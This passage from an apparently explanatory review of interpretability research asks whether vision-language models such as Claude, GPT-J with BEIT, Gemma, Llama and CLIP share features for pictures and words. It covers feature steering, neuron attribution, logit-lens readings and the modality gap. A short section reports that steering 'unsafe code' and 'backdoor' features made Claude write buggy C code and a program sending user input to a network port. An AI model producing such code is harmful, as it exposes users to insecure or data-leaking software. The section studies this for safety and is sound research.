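| 3 | Phrases with "Golden Gate" in them | Places and phone numbers in San Francisco (a second feature) |
| 4 | "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges | Landmarks and nature trails |
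| 5 | Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu | not reported |

Only the first feature appears in both lists. Most of the others in the text list concern the wording, while those in the picture list concern the place. The comparison is rough because the team filtered only the picture list, but it suggests that a picture and a name can share their most specific feature and differ in most others.

The filter also limits what the ranking can show. In the toy example from the first section, one coordinate represented the concept and the other represented the kind of input. Discarding features that fire on an unrelated picture is similar to ignoring the second coordinate. The remaining features show that Claude's representations of pictures and text have something in common, but not how much of its representation of a picture is specific to pictures.

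The team then steered the feature. They split each activation vector $x$ into the dictionary's reconstruction and the error it leaves, changed one latent in the reconstruction, and added the error back unaltered. Setting latent $i$ to a value $c$ therefore gives

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

On a prompt unrelated to the bridge, $f_i(x)$ is zero, so the change is $c$ times the feature's direction. The team applied this change at every position, with $c$ set to ten times the highest activation they had observed. Anthropic reports that Claude then identified itself as the bridge and mentioned it in reply to almost any question.

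Steering only adds the decoder vector, $d_i$, so it doesn't test the encoder vector, $w_i$, which determines whether pictures activate the feature. The team also doesn't report switching the feature off while Claude describes a photograph of the bridge.

The team also set features to values far outside their observed range. Exceeding that range was usually necessary to get interesting results, perhaps because related features would normally be active at the same time. When a feature was set to around a hundred times its observed maximum, Claude typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

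How strongly a feature fires is a poor guide to how much it matters in ordinary use. The team gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off each active feature in turn. Features for California and for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation. Over this sentence and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was 0.12. Both prompts were text, but there is no obvious reason why pictures should be different, so the bridge feature may fire strongly on a photograph and still contribute little to what Claude writes about it.

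### Security flaws and hidden cameras

Photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge look alike, so a feature could respond to them by recognising a red suspension bridge. More abstract features are harder to explain by appearance. Templeton and colleagues found one for unsafe code by looking for features that distinguished secure programs from vulnerable ones. It also fires on pictures of people getting around physical security measures. Another feature fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. The pictures that activate it include hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive inside and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

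These objects look very little alike. The advertisements are weaker evidence than the others because they may contain text that Claude can read. A necklace with a concealed USB drive is stronger evidence, because recognising why it is suspicious takes some knowledge of what such objects are for.

Both features affect the code Claude writes. With the unsafe-code feature set to five times its maximum, Claude wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. Without steering, it made neither mistake. Steering the backdoor feature made it write a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it, and one of the program's variables was called "socket_backdoor".

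The pictures may also mean that the labels are too narrow. If the second feature also fires on text about hidden cameras, "secret access or surveillance" would describe it better than "backdoors in code". Goh and colleagues similarly preferred to see CLIP's neurons as topic features. Claude's dictionary is also organised partly by topic. The features closest in direction to the bridge feature include ones for Alcatraz, the former island prison in San Francisco Bay, and, according to Anthropic, for *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in the city. A broad topic feature that fires on pictures is still multimodal, but it's weaker evidence that each concept has its own unit.

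The team saw two reasons for cautious optimism about safety, though it called both observations very preliminary. First, the features kept their meaning on images, an extreme case of inputs unlike the dictionary's training data. Features need to do this to be useful for checking a model. Second, the features responded both to abstract discussion of a danger and to concrete instances of it, so a dictionary trained on text about a threat might help detect the threat itself.

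### How far the picture examples go

Templeton and colleagues didn't measure what share of Claude's features are multimodal or how reliably any feature fires on pictures of its concept. They drew text examples from two large public datasets, including random samples from different levels of activation as well as the strongest cases, but they picked the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. The four features they examined most closely, including the bridge feature, all fired on relevant pictures, but the team had chosen these features because they were easy to interpret.

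Hand-picked pictures can show that multimodal features exist, but they reveal little about how common such features are. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 features respond to pictures of their concepts. A researcher could still fill several pages with striking examples, and those pages would look much the same if the true number were 900. Choosing the best pictures for a single feature creates the same problem, because it leaves out the pictures that the feature fails to respond to.

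Even with a random sample of pictures, the multimodal share would depend on which features are counted. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens of text. Including them in the total could cut the share to about a third of its value without them. Many of the remaining features track things like programming language syntax or an item's position in a list, and it isn't clear what picture should activate them. A useful count would have to start from concepts that can appear in pictures and allow for the possibility that rare ones have no feature in a dictionary of a given size.

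The paper says that "many" features are multimodal, but Anthropic's summary lists features for cities, people, chemical elements, scientific fields and programming syntax, then describes "these features" as multimodal and multilingual without qualification. The published examples show only that some features are multimodal, though the true share may well be higher.

### Faces and animals drawn in text

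Tarng and colleagues studied whether newer Claude models recognise what a drawing written as text shows. They asked Claude to draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, removed any comments or descriptions that might reveal the subject, and looked at which features fired in Claude Haiku 3.5. They again used dictionaries from a middle layer. This is how they found the "eyes" feature described earlier.

The feature depends on context. An "@" by itself does not activate it, but two of them do if they follow an underscore and a row of slashes that suggest the top of a head. In SVG, a small circle counts as an eye only after a larger circle has established the face. When the team moved the eyes to the top of the file, the feature stopped firing, even though a complete yellow face followed. Claude processes text in order, so it cannot use later lines to interpret a small circle at the top of the file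 as an eye.

However, moving the eyes also changes the drawing. In ASCII, they end up above the head. In SVG, later shapes cover earlier ones, so a filled face would hide any eyes that came before it. A dog that a person had drawn in SVG provided a better test of reading order. Its nose came before its eyes in the code, and no nose feature fired. When the team moved the nose after the eyes, a nose feature fired. This probably changed the picture very little, since a nose and eyes seldom overlap. The features therefore seem to depend on the order of the code as well as on the shapes it describes.

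The mistakes also suggest that expectation strongly affects which features activate. When the team examined another drawing of a dog with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ears and nose weakly activated the feature for eyes. After the team moved the curves for the mouth and tail elsewhere in the file, the feature for mouths fired most strongly on the dog's red collar. The team compares this to seeing faces in clouds. They don't know whether the feature fired because of the collar's shape and colour or because the collar's code now came close to the code for the eyes.

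To test whether features can also change a drawing, the team gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face and asked for another in a similar style. They looked for features using ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes or cats, and steered those features while the model drew. Turning down a feature called "say smile" produced a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate strengths. Steering the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Turning up "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and turning up "say wrinkles" added wrinkles.

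This goes further than the bridge experiment in one respect, because features chosen by their response to prose changed a different kind of output in the expected way. But most of the features that steered drawings best were not the ones that recognised things in them. "Say smile" is what the team calls a motor feature, which is active just before the model is likely to produce a particular word. Features that fire on a smile already in the input were less effective, so even within text, recognising a smile and producing one may involve different units. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), two of whom also worked on the drawings, later reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict how well it steers.

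Anthropic's researchers found features of this kind in models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, so the features aren't unique to one version of Claude. The evidence is still preliminary, and the researchers ask readers to treat their updates like early experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. They don't say how many features they tried or how often a feature that fires on a word fails to fire on a drawing of the same thing.

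SVG files on the web often have labels such as "left eye" next to the relevant shapes, and Claude may have learned to link words and shapes from those labels during training. The team removed the labels from its test drawings, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The drawings were also text tokens, so the results don't show whether photographs activate the same features.

### Open dictionaries and models that accept images

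Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's activations, but they can now run similar tests on open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with up to about a million latents each. The larger Gemma 3 models accept images, but the team trained the dictionaries on text, as Anthropic did with Claude's.

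*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen team, provides feature dictionaries for every layer of seven models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper describes the training material only as in-house pretraining data, and its applications, such as detecting toxic text and stopping a model from switching languages, mostly concern text. Some of the dictionaries are for Qwen3.5, which Qwen says was trained on images and text together from an early stage, a method called early fusion. These dictionaries could help to answer a question that the work on Claude left open, which is whether shared features come from an adapter added to a finished language model. A shared feature in Qwen3.5 would be harder to attribute to such an adapter.

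Anyone who runs these dictionaries on pictures will need to be careful about what counts as firing. The dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* keep the 50 or 100 strongest latents at each position and set the rest to zero, so even an activation vector unlike anything in the training data will normally have that many active latents. Some of their labels may fit the picture by chance.

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) ran text-trained dictionaries on activations at image positions in two slightly older Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They connected a vision encoder to each language model with a linear adapter and trained only the adapter. They then measured how accurately the dictionary rebuilt those activations and how many latents it needed.

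In the Gemma models, image activations looked unlike text activations through most of the network. Reconstruction error was high and too many latents were active until the last layers, where both measures came close to their values for text. In Llama, they never came close. The team also took the three most active latents at each layer and asked another language model whether at least one of their descriptions matched something in the picture. The match rate rose in Gemma's later layers but stayed low throughout Llama.

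These results don't directly contradict those from Claude. Kravets and colleagues averaged over all image positions, whereas Templeton and colleagues showed selected examples, and a dictionary can do badly on average but still contain some features that respond to the right images. The models also differ in size and possibly in how they were connected to vision. But the failure in Llama shows that a dictionary trained on text doesn't always work on images, even if the model can answer questions about them.

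Kravets and colleagues then trained the adapter to produce activations that the dictionary could rebuild. They added the reconstruction error to the usual loss for predicting text:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{l \in M} \big\| \text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \big\|^2$$

Here $e^l$ is the activation at an image position in layer $l$, $\text{SAE}_l(e^l)$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and $M$ is the set of penalized layers. The language model and the dictionaries stayed fixed. Image activations then resembled text activations from the first layer on, in both Llama and Gemma. This is expected, since the new term rewards it. The match rate also roughly tripled on average, which is more informative because the loss contains nothing about what the latents mean.

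They also steered features at image positions, which the study of Claude did not do. For each of 100 photographs, they subtracted a concept's direction from the patches that showed an object, or added the direction of a different concept, and asked the model to describe the picture. In one example, adding "dog" at a cat's position made the model describe a dog on the same couch. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on images without captions. Steering counts as a full success if it changes the object in the description without adding details absent from the photograph, and as a partial success if it changes the object but the model invents other details.

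| Adapter | Change | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Remove object | 10 | 2 | 88 |
| Ordinary training | Replace object | 3 | 0 | 97 |
| With dictionary penalty | Remove object | 47 | 49 | 4 |
| With dictionary penalty | Replace object | 59 | 28 | 13 |

A direction learned from text can therefore control what a language model reports about one part of a picture, but in this setup it seldom did so until the researchers trained the adapter for that purpose. The choice of encoder also made a large difference. With CLIP, steering failed for 78 of the removals and 89 of the replacements even with the penalty, apparently because CLIP spreads information about an object across the picture. The position that most strongly activated an object's latent lay on the object only 20% of the time with CLIP, compared with 93% for DINOv2.

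Another option is to adapt the dictionary to images. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) starts with dictionaries for a language model and continues training them on a version of that model that accepts images, using 50,000 image-question pairs. It trains one set on all input positions, one on image positions only and one on text positions only. The dictionaries trained on text positions had the lowest reconstruction error and changed least from the originals. Feature directions shifted more in the other two sets, especially in early layers, which the paper attributes to a gap between the adapter's output and the language model's usual activations.

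The researchers used the text-only version for the rest of their work and released text-only dictionaries for two open models, PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-MORE, as *MMDiff*. They reason that a picture affects the answer when text positions draw on information from image positions, so its influence should be visible in the text positions. Because these dictionaries were trained without image positions, they are better suited to finding out what a language model takes from a picture than to showing whether activations at image positions use the same directions as words.

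## The case that pictures are translated into concepts learned from text

A language model trained only on text probably has units for horses before anyone connects it to a vision encoder. According to the translation view, connecting the two adds no new concepts, and the adapter only has to turn pictures into vectors that activate units the model already has. A language model whose weights stay frozen while researchers add vision is a better test of this view than Claude, whose adapter, if it has one, is undocumented.

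Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, built models that suit this test. They connected GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, to several vision encoders in turn. They froze both parts and trained only a single linear layer between them, using about 3 million captioned pictures. This layer can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates of an image vector, but it applies the same matrix to every picture. If GPT-J can describe pictures through it, the image vectors must already be arranged somewhat like the vectors GPT-J uses for text.

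One of the encoders, BEIT, learned by predicting hidden parts of images, without captions or labels. With BEIT, GPT-J's captions named the right animal 13% of the time, compared with 59% for CLIP and 0.4% for an untrained encoder. When the captions named the wrong animal, the names given with BEIT were about as close to the right one as those given with CLIP, judged by a standard taxonomy of word meanings. BEIT's output apparently conveyed the general kind of animal, but much less often the specific animal.

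### Tracing a caption back to neurons

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of the BEIT version. GPT-J had been trained without images and BEIT without text. They compare this setup to William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke, whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. The comparison isn't exact, because the linear layer was trained on captioned pictures.

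BEIT cuts a picture into 196 patches and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. The linear layer turns each vector into one of 4,096 numbers, the same length as GPT-J's word vectors. GPT-J receives the 196 vectors followed by the words "A picture of", and completes the caption by choosing the most probable token at each step. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 neurons, or about 459,000 neurons in total.

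To find the neurons behind a caption, the team took its first noun, $c$, and the score $y_c$ that GPT-J gave this word before converting scores to probabilities. They then gave each neuron $k$ an attribution score at image patch $p$:

$$g_{k,c} = Z^k_p \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z^k_p}$$

Here $Z^k_p$ is the neuron's value at that patch, and the derivative is how much the word's score rises per unit of a slight increase in that value. If a neuron has a value of 2 and each extra unit adds 0.3 to the score for "horse", its attribution score is 0.6. This estimates how much the word's score would drop if the neuron were off. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the effect is proportional to the neuron's value, but a single backward pass through the network gives the scores for all neurons.

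When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream. To describe each neuron in words, the team then multiplied this vector by GPT-J's unembedding matrix, which normally converts the last layer's vector into a score for every token. The result is a ranking of the tokens that the neuron promotes. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, the list includes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden", and the neuron is active on the parts of pictures that show horses.

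Many neurons were harder to interpret. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each picture, only half mostly promoted English words of three or more letters. One neuron in layer 9 ranked in the top 20 for five of seven randomly chosen pictures, even though it promotes tokens such as "lihood" and "Advertisements". A high attribution score therefore doesn't guarantee that a neuron represents something in the picture.

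### Did the linear layer do the translating?

The linear layer might already turn a picture of a horse into something close to the word "horse". To check, Schwettmann and colleagues found the five tokens nearest to each projected image vector. For a photograph of a snowboarder, these included "nav", "GY" and "done". They then used CLIPScore, which is based on how similar CLIP rates a text and an image, to measure how well such lists fit their pictures. The table compares the scores for several kinds of text.

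| Text compared with the picture | Mean CLIPScore |
|---|---|
| Tokens nearest to random vectors | 19.22 |
| Tokens nearest to the projected image vectors | 19.17 |
| Words decoded from neurons, paired with pictures at random | 21.74 |
| Words decoded from the picture's own top neurons | 23.43 |
| GPT-J's caption | 23.62 |
| Nouns from human captions | 27.89 |

The projected vectors did no better than random ones. The team also compared the two distributions of scores with a statistic, $D$, that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. $D$ was 0.037 between the projected and random vectors, which was not significant, and more than 0.9 between the projected vectors and the human nouns. The neurons did better than their own baseline and came close to the captions. Their scores use the best match for each picture, so comparing them directly with the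 first two rows would be misleading.

Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10, so the horse neuron is later than most. The authors conclude that translation happens inside GPT-J and not in the linear layer. The projected vectors must still contain the information, because GPT-J receives the picture only through them, but it isn't stored near the names of the things in the picture. Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, reached a similar conclusion by fine-tuning models on specialised images from four datasets. The models improved at the task, but the projection didn't get better at extracting the relevant visual attributes, even when it was the only part trained.

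### What the horse neuron leaves open

Schwettmann and colleagues then switched off neurons in order of their attribution scores. Switching off 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the probability of the caption's noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This shows that GPT-J relies heavily on a small share of its neurons to name what is in a picture. But the team had ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that same noun, so the result mainly confirms that the estimates were good and is weaker evidence about what the neurons represent.

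Two other tests are more informative about meaning. In the first, the team compared the image patches where a neuron was most active with outlines people had drawn around objects. Across 12 categories, the selected neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers did. In the second, the team picked the 20 neurons that came up most often for each of ten ImageNet classes and measured their activity on new pictures. The neurons were more active on pictures from their own class than on pictures from the other classes.

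The quality of the captions limits these findings, because if a caption names the wrong thing, the method finds neurons for the wrong thing. The paper describes the BEIT version's captions as on par with the CLIP version's. But on photographs from COCO, which both teams used, Merullo and colleagues scored the BEIT version at 22.3 for agreement with human captions and the CLIP version at 54.9.

A more basic gap is that the study starts from captioning and never tests whether each neuron fires on the matching word in text. The output weights show which words a neuron promotes, but not what activates it. In text, the horse neuron might fire on the word "horse", or after "she saddled her", when a word about horses is likely to come next. Tarng and colleagues found a similar difference in Claude between features that recognise a smile and features that make the model say "smile". Because GPT-J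 was frozen, its training on text must have produced the neuron. The neuron probably has some related use in text, but it is still unknown whether it responds alike to the picture and the word.

### The layer at which image vectors fit a text dictionary

A dictionary trained on a language model's text activations can fill part of this gap, because researchers can see what text activates its latents. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) repeated the frozen design with CLIP and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma's weights didn't change, so existing dictionaries for each of its 26 layers remained valid.

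They measured reconstruction error, the number of active latents, and how often the descriptions of the strongest latents matched the picture. Before measuring the matches, they removed latents that fired on more than 5% of the pictures or more than 0.5% of the text, since such latents could fit almost anything. Kravets and colleagues later adopted all three measures.

All three measures converged around layer 18. In earlier layers, reconstruction was poor, too many latents were active, and few descriptions matched. From that layer on, image positions activated features the model had learned from text, and the descriptions often fitted the picture. This supports the translation view more directly than the GPT-J study does, because each latent's description comes from the text that activates it.

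Kravets and colleagues found the same late convergence in Gemma but none in Llama without their dictionary penalty, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. The penalty also improved the Llama model's results on most standard tests, so ordinary training evidently hadn't produced a more text-like mapping that would have worked at least as well. With the penalty, even abstract features had the expected effect. When the team steered a feature for sadness at the position of a dog playing with a ball, the model stopped describing the dog as happy.

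The two studies measured different things, which could explain why one points to layer 18 of 26 and the other to layers 5 to 10 of 28 in GPT-J. A few neurons can respond to a horse while the rest of the vector is still unlike text. A dictionary trained on text also has no latents for information that never occurs in text, so purely visual detail shows up as error. *Line of Sight* (2025) instead trained a dictionary of about 32,000 latents on a balanced mixture of image and text positions, so that it could learn features for both. In an exploratory analysis of LLaVA 1.5, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1% of latents for pictures and text about the same ImageNet class, and found some overlap for most of the classes it examined.

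Vector length may explain part of the mismatch in early layers. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that image vectors in LLaVA are much longer than text vectors. If an image vector points in the same direction as a text vector but is ten times as long, and the dictionary rebuilds both with the same relative accuracy, the squared error for the image vector is 100 times as large. The longer vector will also push more latents above their thresholds. The dictionary studies found both high error and too many active latents in early layers, so image and text vectors there might share more directions than these two measures suggest. Nobody seems to have tested this in the Gemma and Llama models.

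### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that the middle layers of a language model place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are English, Chinese, code, sound or pictures. The name comes from a theory that the human brain has a hub where information from the different senses comes together. For a picture and its caption, the hypothesis predicts that

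$$\text{sim}(h_{\text{picture}}, h_{\text{caption}}) > \text{sim}(h_{\text{picture}}, h_{\text{other caption}})$$

where each $h$ is an activation vector from the same layer and sim is cosine similarity. The second part of the hypothesis is that the model's main training language acts as a scaffold for this space. When Llama 3 processes Chinese text, for instance, its activations between layers 17 and 31 are closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself.

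To show this, the team used the logit lens: they applied the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's activations, as if that layer were the last, and checked which tokens scored highest. Schwettmann and colleagues used the same method to decode neurons.

For 1,000 photographs, matching captions were closer than other captions in both LLaVA and Chameleon, a model trained on images and text together. This is a fairly weak form of sharing, because the test only compares distances between pictures and texts. If there were a large modality gap, with all pictures far from all texts, it would affect these distances about equally, and the models could still pass the test.

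The team also gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. In some middle layers, the top token was the correct colour word just over 20% of the time. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, but low for such simple images.

In the most interesting test, the researchers showed Chameleon images with two colours and replaced the activations for one of them with the output vector for a new colour word minus the output vector for the old one. They counted a success only if the model named the new colour and still got the untouched colour right, which rules out a general bias towards the inserted word. At the best layer, this worked in more than 80% of 48 cases. Chameleon can evidently use a direction taken from words at an image position, but the test doesn't show that a real patch of red produces that direction by itself.

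The hub hypothesis is broader than the translation view. Chameleon was not built by connecting an adapter to a finished language model, so if it has a hub, pictures and text may have shaped that hub together. Researchers might find such a hub easiest to interpret through English even if its concepts did not come from English.

### Reading image positions as words

If pictures are translated into language, it should be possible to read the translation. Until recently, the evidence suggested that it becomes readable only fairly deep in the network. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that the logit lens gave fitting words for image positions in late layers. Removing the positions that showed an object, along with their neighbours, made the model much worse at identifying it. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the lens yields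 "plate", "white" and "round" for a plate only from the middle layers on.

The logit lens has a weakness that could produce this pattern by itself. It uses the output matrix, so it works best near the output, and it tends to show the text the model would output next. For one picture containing the written word "couch", it returned "es" and "potato", which could plausibly follow it.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compare image vectors with the vectors of words in context. They ran almost 3 million captions through each language model and stored the words' activations at eight layers. They then looked up the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to each image vector. For example, a patch of a church tower was closest to "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower with clocks. They used GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the five words fitted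 the patch, was related to it, or described something elsewhere in the picture.

On average, 68% of image vectors passed this test across the 15 models and all the layers studied. The same judge passed 24% with the logit lens and 32% when image vectors were compared with the language model's input word vectors. In the nine models the team built, which used frozen encoders and language models, LatentLens gave high pass rates from the input onwards. In three existing models, the rate dropped sharply at some layers. In a November 2026 update, the team traced these drops to a few text vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most image vectors, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension removed the drops and left pass rates of about 50% to 80%.

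The judge's standard is generous, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the 68% figure. Fan and colleagues used a much stricter standard, counting an image vector only if it lay on a labelled object and that exact label was among the five nearest input word vectors. About 2% met this standard at the input, and the share levelled off at about 10% after the seventh layer. They also found that around 40% of the image vectors carry no information specific to the picture. Removing the least useful kind, about 30% of all image vectors, slightly improved LLaVA's results.

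These findings weaken the claim that translation begins only inside the language model. Schwettmann and colleagues compared the projected vectors with input word vectors, a method that missed most of the readable vectors in the LatentLens study. Similarly, Kravets and colleagues found that Llama's image activations never fitted a text dictionary, but LatentLens found most image activations readable in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The difference may arise partly because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. Nobody has yet run LatentLens on the original combination of BEIT and GPT-J, so the result from Schwettmann and colleagues could still be right for that model.

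Image vectors at the input were most similar to text vectors from the middle of the network, often from layer 8 or 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap". The first layers of a language model adjust each word's vector to reflect its meaning in context, and the adapter seems to produce vectors that already resemble the result. If so, image vectors should be able to skip those layers. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA with the image vectors entering at layer 5, and its average score rose slightly, from 52.7 to 53.3. With entry at layer 10, it fell to 51.3.

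### How much of the concept comes from text

An image vector's closeness to a word doesn't mean that the model uses the word's features. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the readings affect the model's answers. They found that image vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text, were about as readable as those from other encoders. But captions from the DINOv2 models averaged 4.4 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP, both trained on captions. An image vector can apparently lie close to a fitting word and still lack much of what the language model needs to describe the picture.

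Late layers can also be less readable than middle ones. In layers 26 to 28 of the model studied by *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens often decoded image positions as commas, articles or prepositions. After the researchers removed a component common to text in general, the same positions decoded as words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The visual content had remained in directions perpendicular to the text component that hid it. This fits poorly with the simple account that pictures become steadily more like language as they pass through the network.

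The results for BEIT and DINOv2 also complicate the idea that the concepts come from text. A linear layer can't create the difference between a horse and a boat, so an encoder trained without text must already separate the two in some form. Merullo and colleagues conclude that vision and language models independently learn similarly structured concepts, a claim that the section on model size examines. If so, the adapter matches two existing sets of concepts, and training on text produces the language model's units but not all of the distinctions they respond to.

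## The case that words and pictures keep separate directions

A third group of researchers thinks a concept often has one direction for images and another for text, even in models like CLIP, which are trained to place a picture close to its caption. These researchers think the two directions are close enough for the model to match pictures with captions, but too far apart for a single feature to represent both accurately. The one-unit view and the translation view, by contrast, both expect a photograph of a horse and the word "horse" to end up on a common direction.

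Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for this view in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, where they measure the angle between a concept's image and text directions. Their claim is easy to confuse with the modality gap, which is also a difference between image and text vectors but need not involve concepts.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues first identified the separation between CLIP's image vectors and its caption vectors in *Mind the Gap* (2022). In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026), Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average text vector from the average image vector for 23 combinations of a dataset and a version of CLIP or SigLIP, a similar model from Google. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared length of this difference. An input's position along that direction was enough to tell whether it was an image or a text.

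This direction plays the same role as the second coordinate in the toy network from the first section, which only marked the kind of input. Contrastive training can leave such a marker in place because it doesn't affect the loss. Suppose that each image vector is $x_i = u_i + a\,e$ and each caption vector is $y_j = v_j + b\,e$, where $e$ is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to every $u_i$ and $v_j$. The similarity between an image and a caption is then

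$$x_i \cdot y_j = u_i \cdot v_j + ab$$

Every image-caption pair gets the same extra similarity, $ab$, whether or not the caption belongs to the image. CLIP's loss depends only on how much more similar the true pairs are than the mismatched ones, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the loss.

In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove that training can lead to this arrangement. In an untrained CLIP, images and captions form two tight clusters that are far apart. Training first flattens each cluster along the line that connects them. After that, under certain conditions, the forces along this line cancel out, and training aligns images with captions in every other direction but leaves the gap unchanged.

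Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so the outputs of two separate encoders start out apart. They argue that mismatched training pairs and a low temperature then keep the outputs apart. The loss divides similarities by the temperature, so a low temperature magnifies small differences between them. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, instead attribute the gap to an imbalance of information, because a photograph shows far more than its caption describes.

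Two experiments suggest that the contrastive loss can create a gap on its own. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed the factors that earlier work had proposed and still found a gap at the end of training. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two encoders with the same starting weights on only images of handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, where CLIP's temperature ends up, the outputs of the two encoders moved apart almost immediately. A gap therefore doesn't require different kinds of input or different starting weights, although these may still enlarge the one in CLIP. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cautions that most proposed explanations rest on numerical examples with few data pairs.

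A gap of this kind doesn't show that concepts have separate directions, because $u_i$ and $v_i$ in the formula above could be identical for every true pair. Lee and colleagues prove that a gap implies different directions for at least one concept. But their model has no separate constant for each modality, so "being an image" would have to count as a concept, and it could be the only one whose directions differ.

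However, real models don't fit the idealised picture exactly. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted the constant offset from image vectors, 27% of the models' classifications changed and average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. The class names lie at slightly different positions along the gap direction, so the offset favours some names over others. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, found that image and text vectors remain clearly separated even after a shift that gives them the same average. The two kinds of vector must therefore differ by more than a constant, and separate directions for the same concept could be part of the difference.

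### Measuring the angle

Lee and colleagues write an image vector $x$ and the vector $y$ of its caption as

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i \qquad\qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, which is zero for most concepts in any one pair. The unit vectors $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are the directions that represent the concept in images and in text, respectively. The picture and the caption have the same strengths, which is a simplification because captions leave a lot out. In this model $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ can be the same or different, so whether they differ has to be measured.

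The team estimated the directions by training one dictionary on image vectors and another on text vectors, each with 8,192 latents. Each latent's feature direction is an estimate of some $\phi_i$ or $\psi_j$. Each dictionary has its own constant vector, which can absorb the average of its modality. Comparing the feature directions is therefore similar to measuring each concept from the centre of its own cluster, as in the toy network, and the constant part of the modality gap should have little effect on the comparison.

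The latents are numbered arbitrarily, so the team had to work out which image latent corresponds to which text latent. They ran captioned photographs from COCO through both dictionaries and calculated how strongly each image latent's activation correlated with each text latent's. They then calculated the cosine distance for each pair of latents, which is 1 minus the cosine, so identical directions score 0 and perpendicular ones score 1.

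They did this for four CLIP-type models: CLIP, SigLIP2, MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP. Latents that fired together more consistently also had closer directions, but even when the correlation was 0.8 or higher, the distances did not cluster around zero. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results. In CLIP, for example, an image latent and a text latent both respond to baseball and have a correlation of 0.67, but their directions are 0.42 apart.

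Latents can also fire together because their concepts tend to occur together. An image latent for bats might pair up with a text latent for baseball, and their directions would differ simply because the concepts do. The team therefore ran a second test using the objects that people had labelled in the COCO photographs. For each of 65 categories, they picked the image latent that best distinguished photographs with the object from photographs without it. They picked a text latent in the same way, using captions that did or didn't mention the object. The mean distance between the two latents' directions was 0.511, equivalent to a cosine of 0.489 and an angle of about 61 degrees. Lee and colleagues report only this average and don't say which model it comes from.

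Some of this distance must be measurement error, because training two dictionaries on the same vectors never produces exactly the same directions. To measure this error, the team trained each dictionary twice from different random starting points. The table gives mean distances for pairs of latents with a correlation of at least 0.6.

| Latents compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Two image dictionaries | 0.168 |
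| Two text dictionaries | 0.170 |
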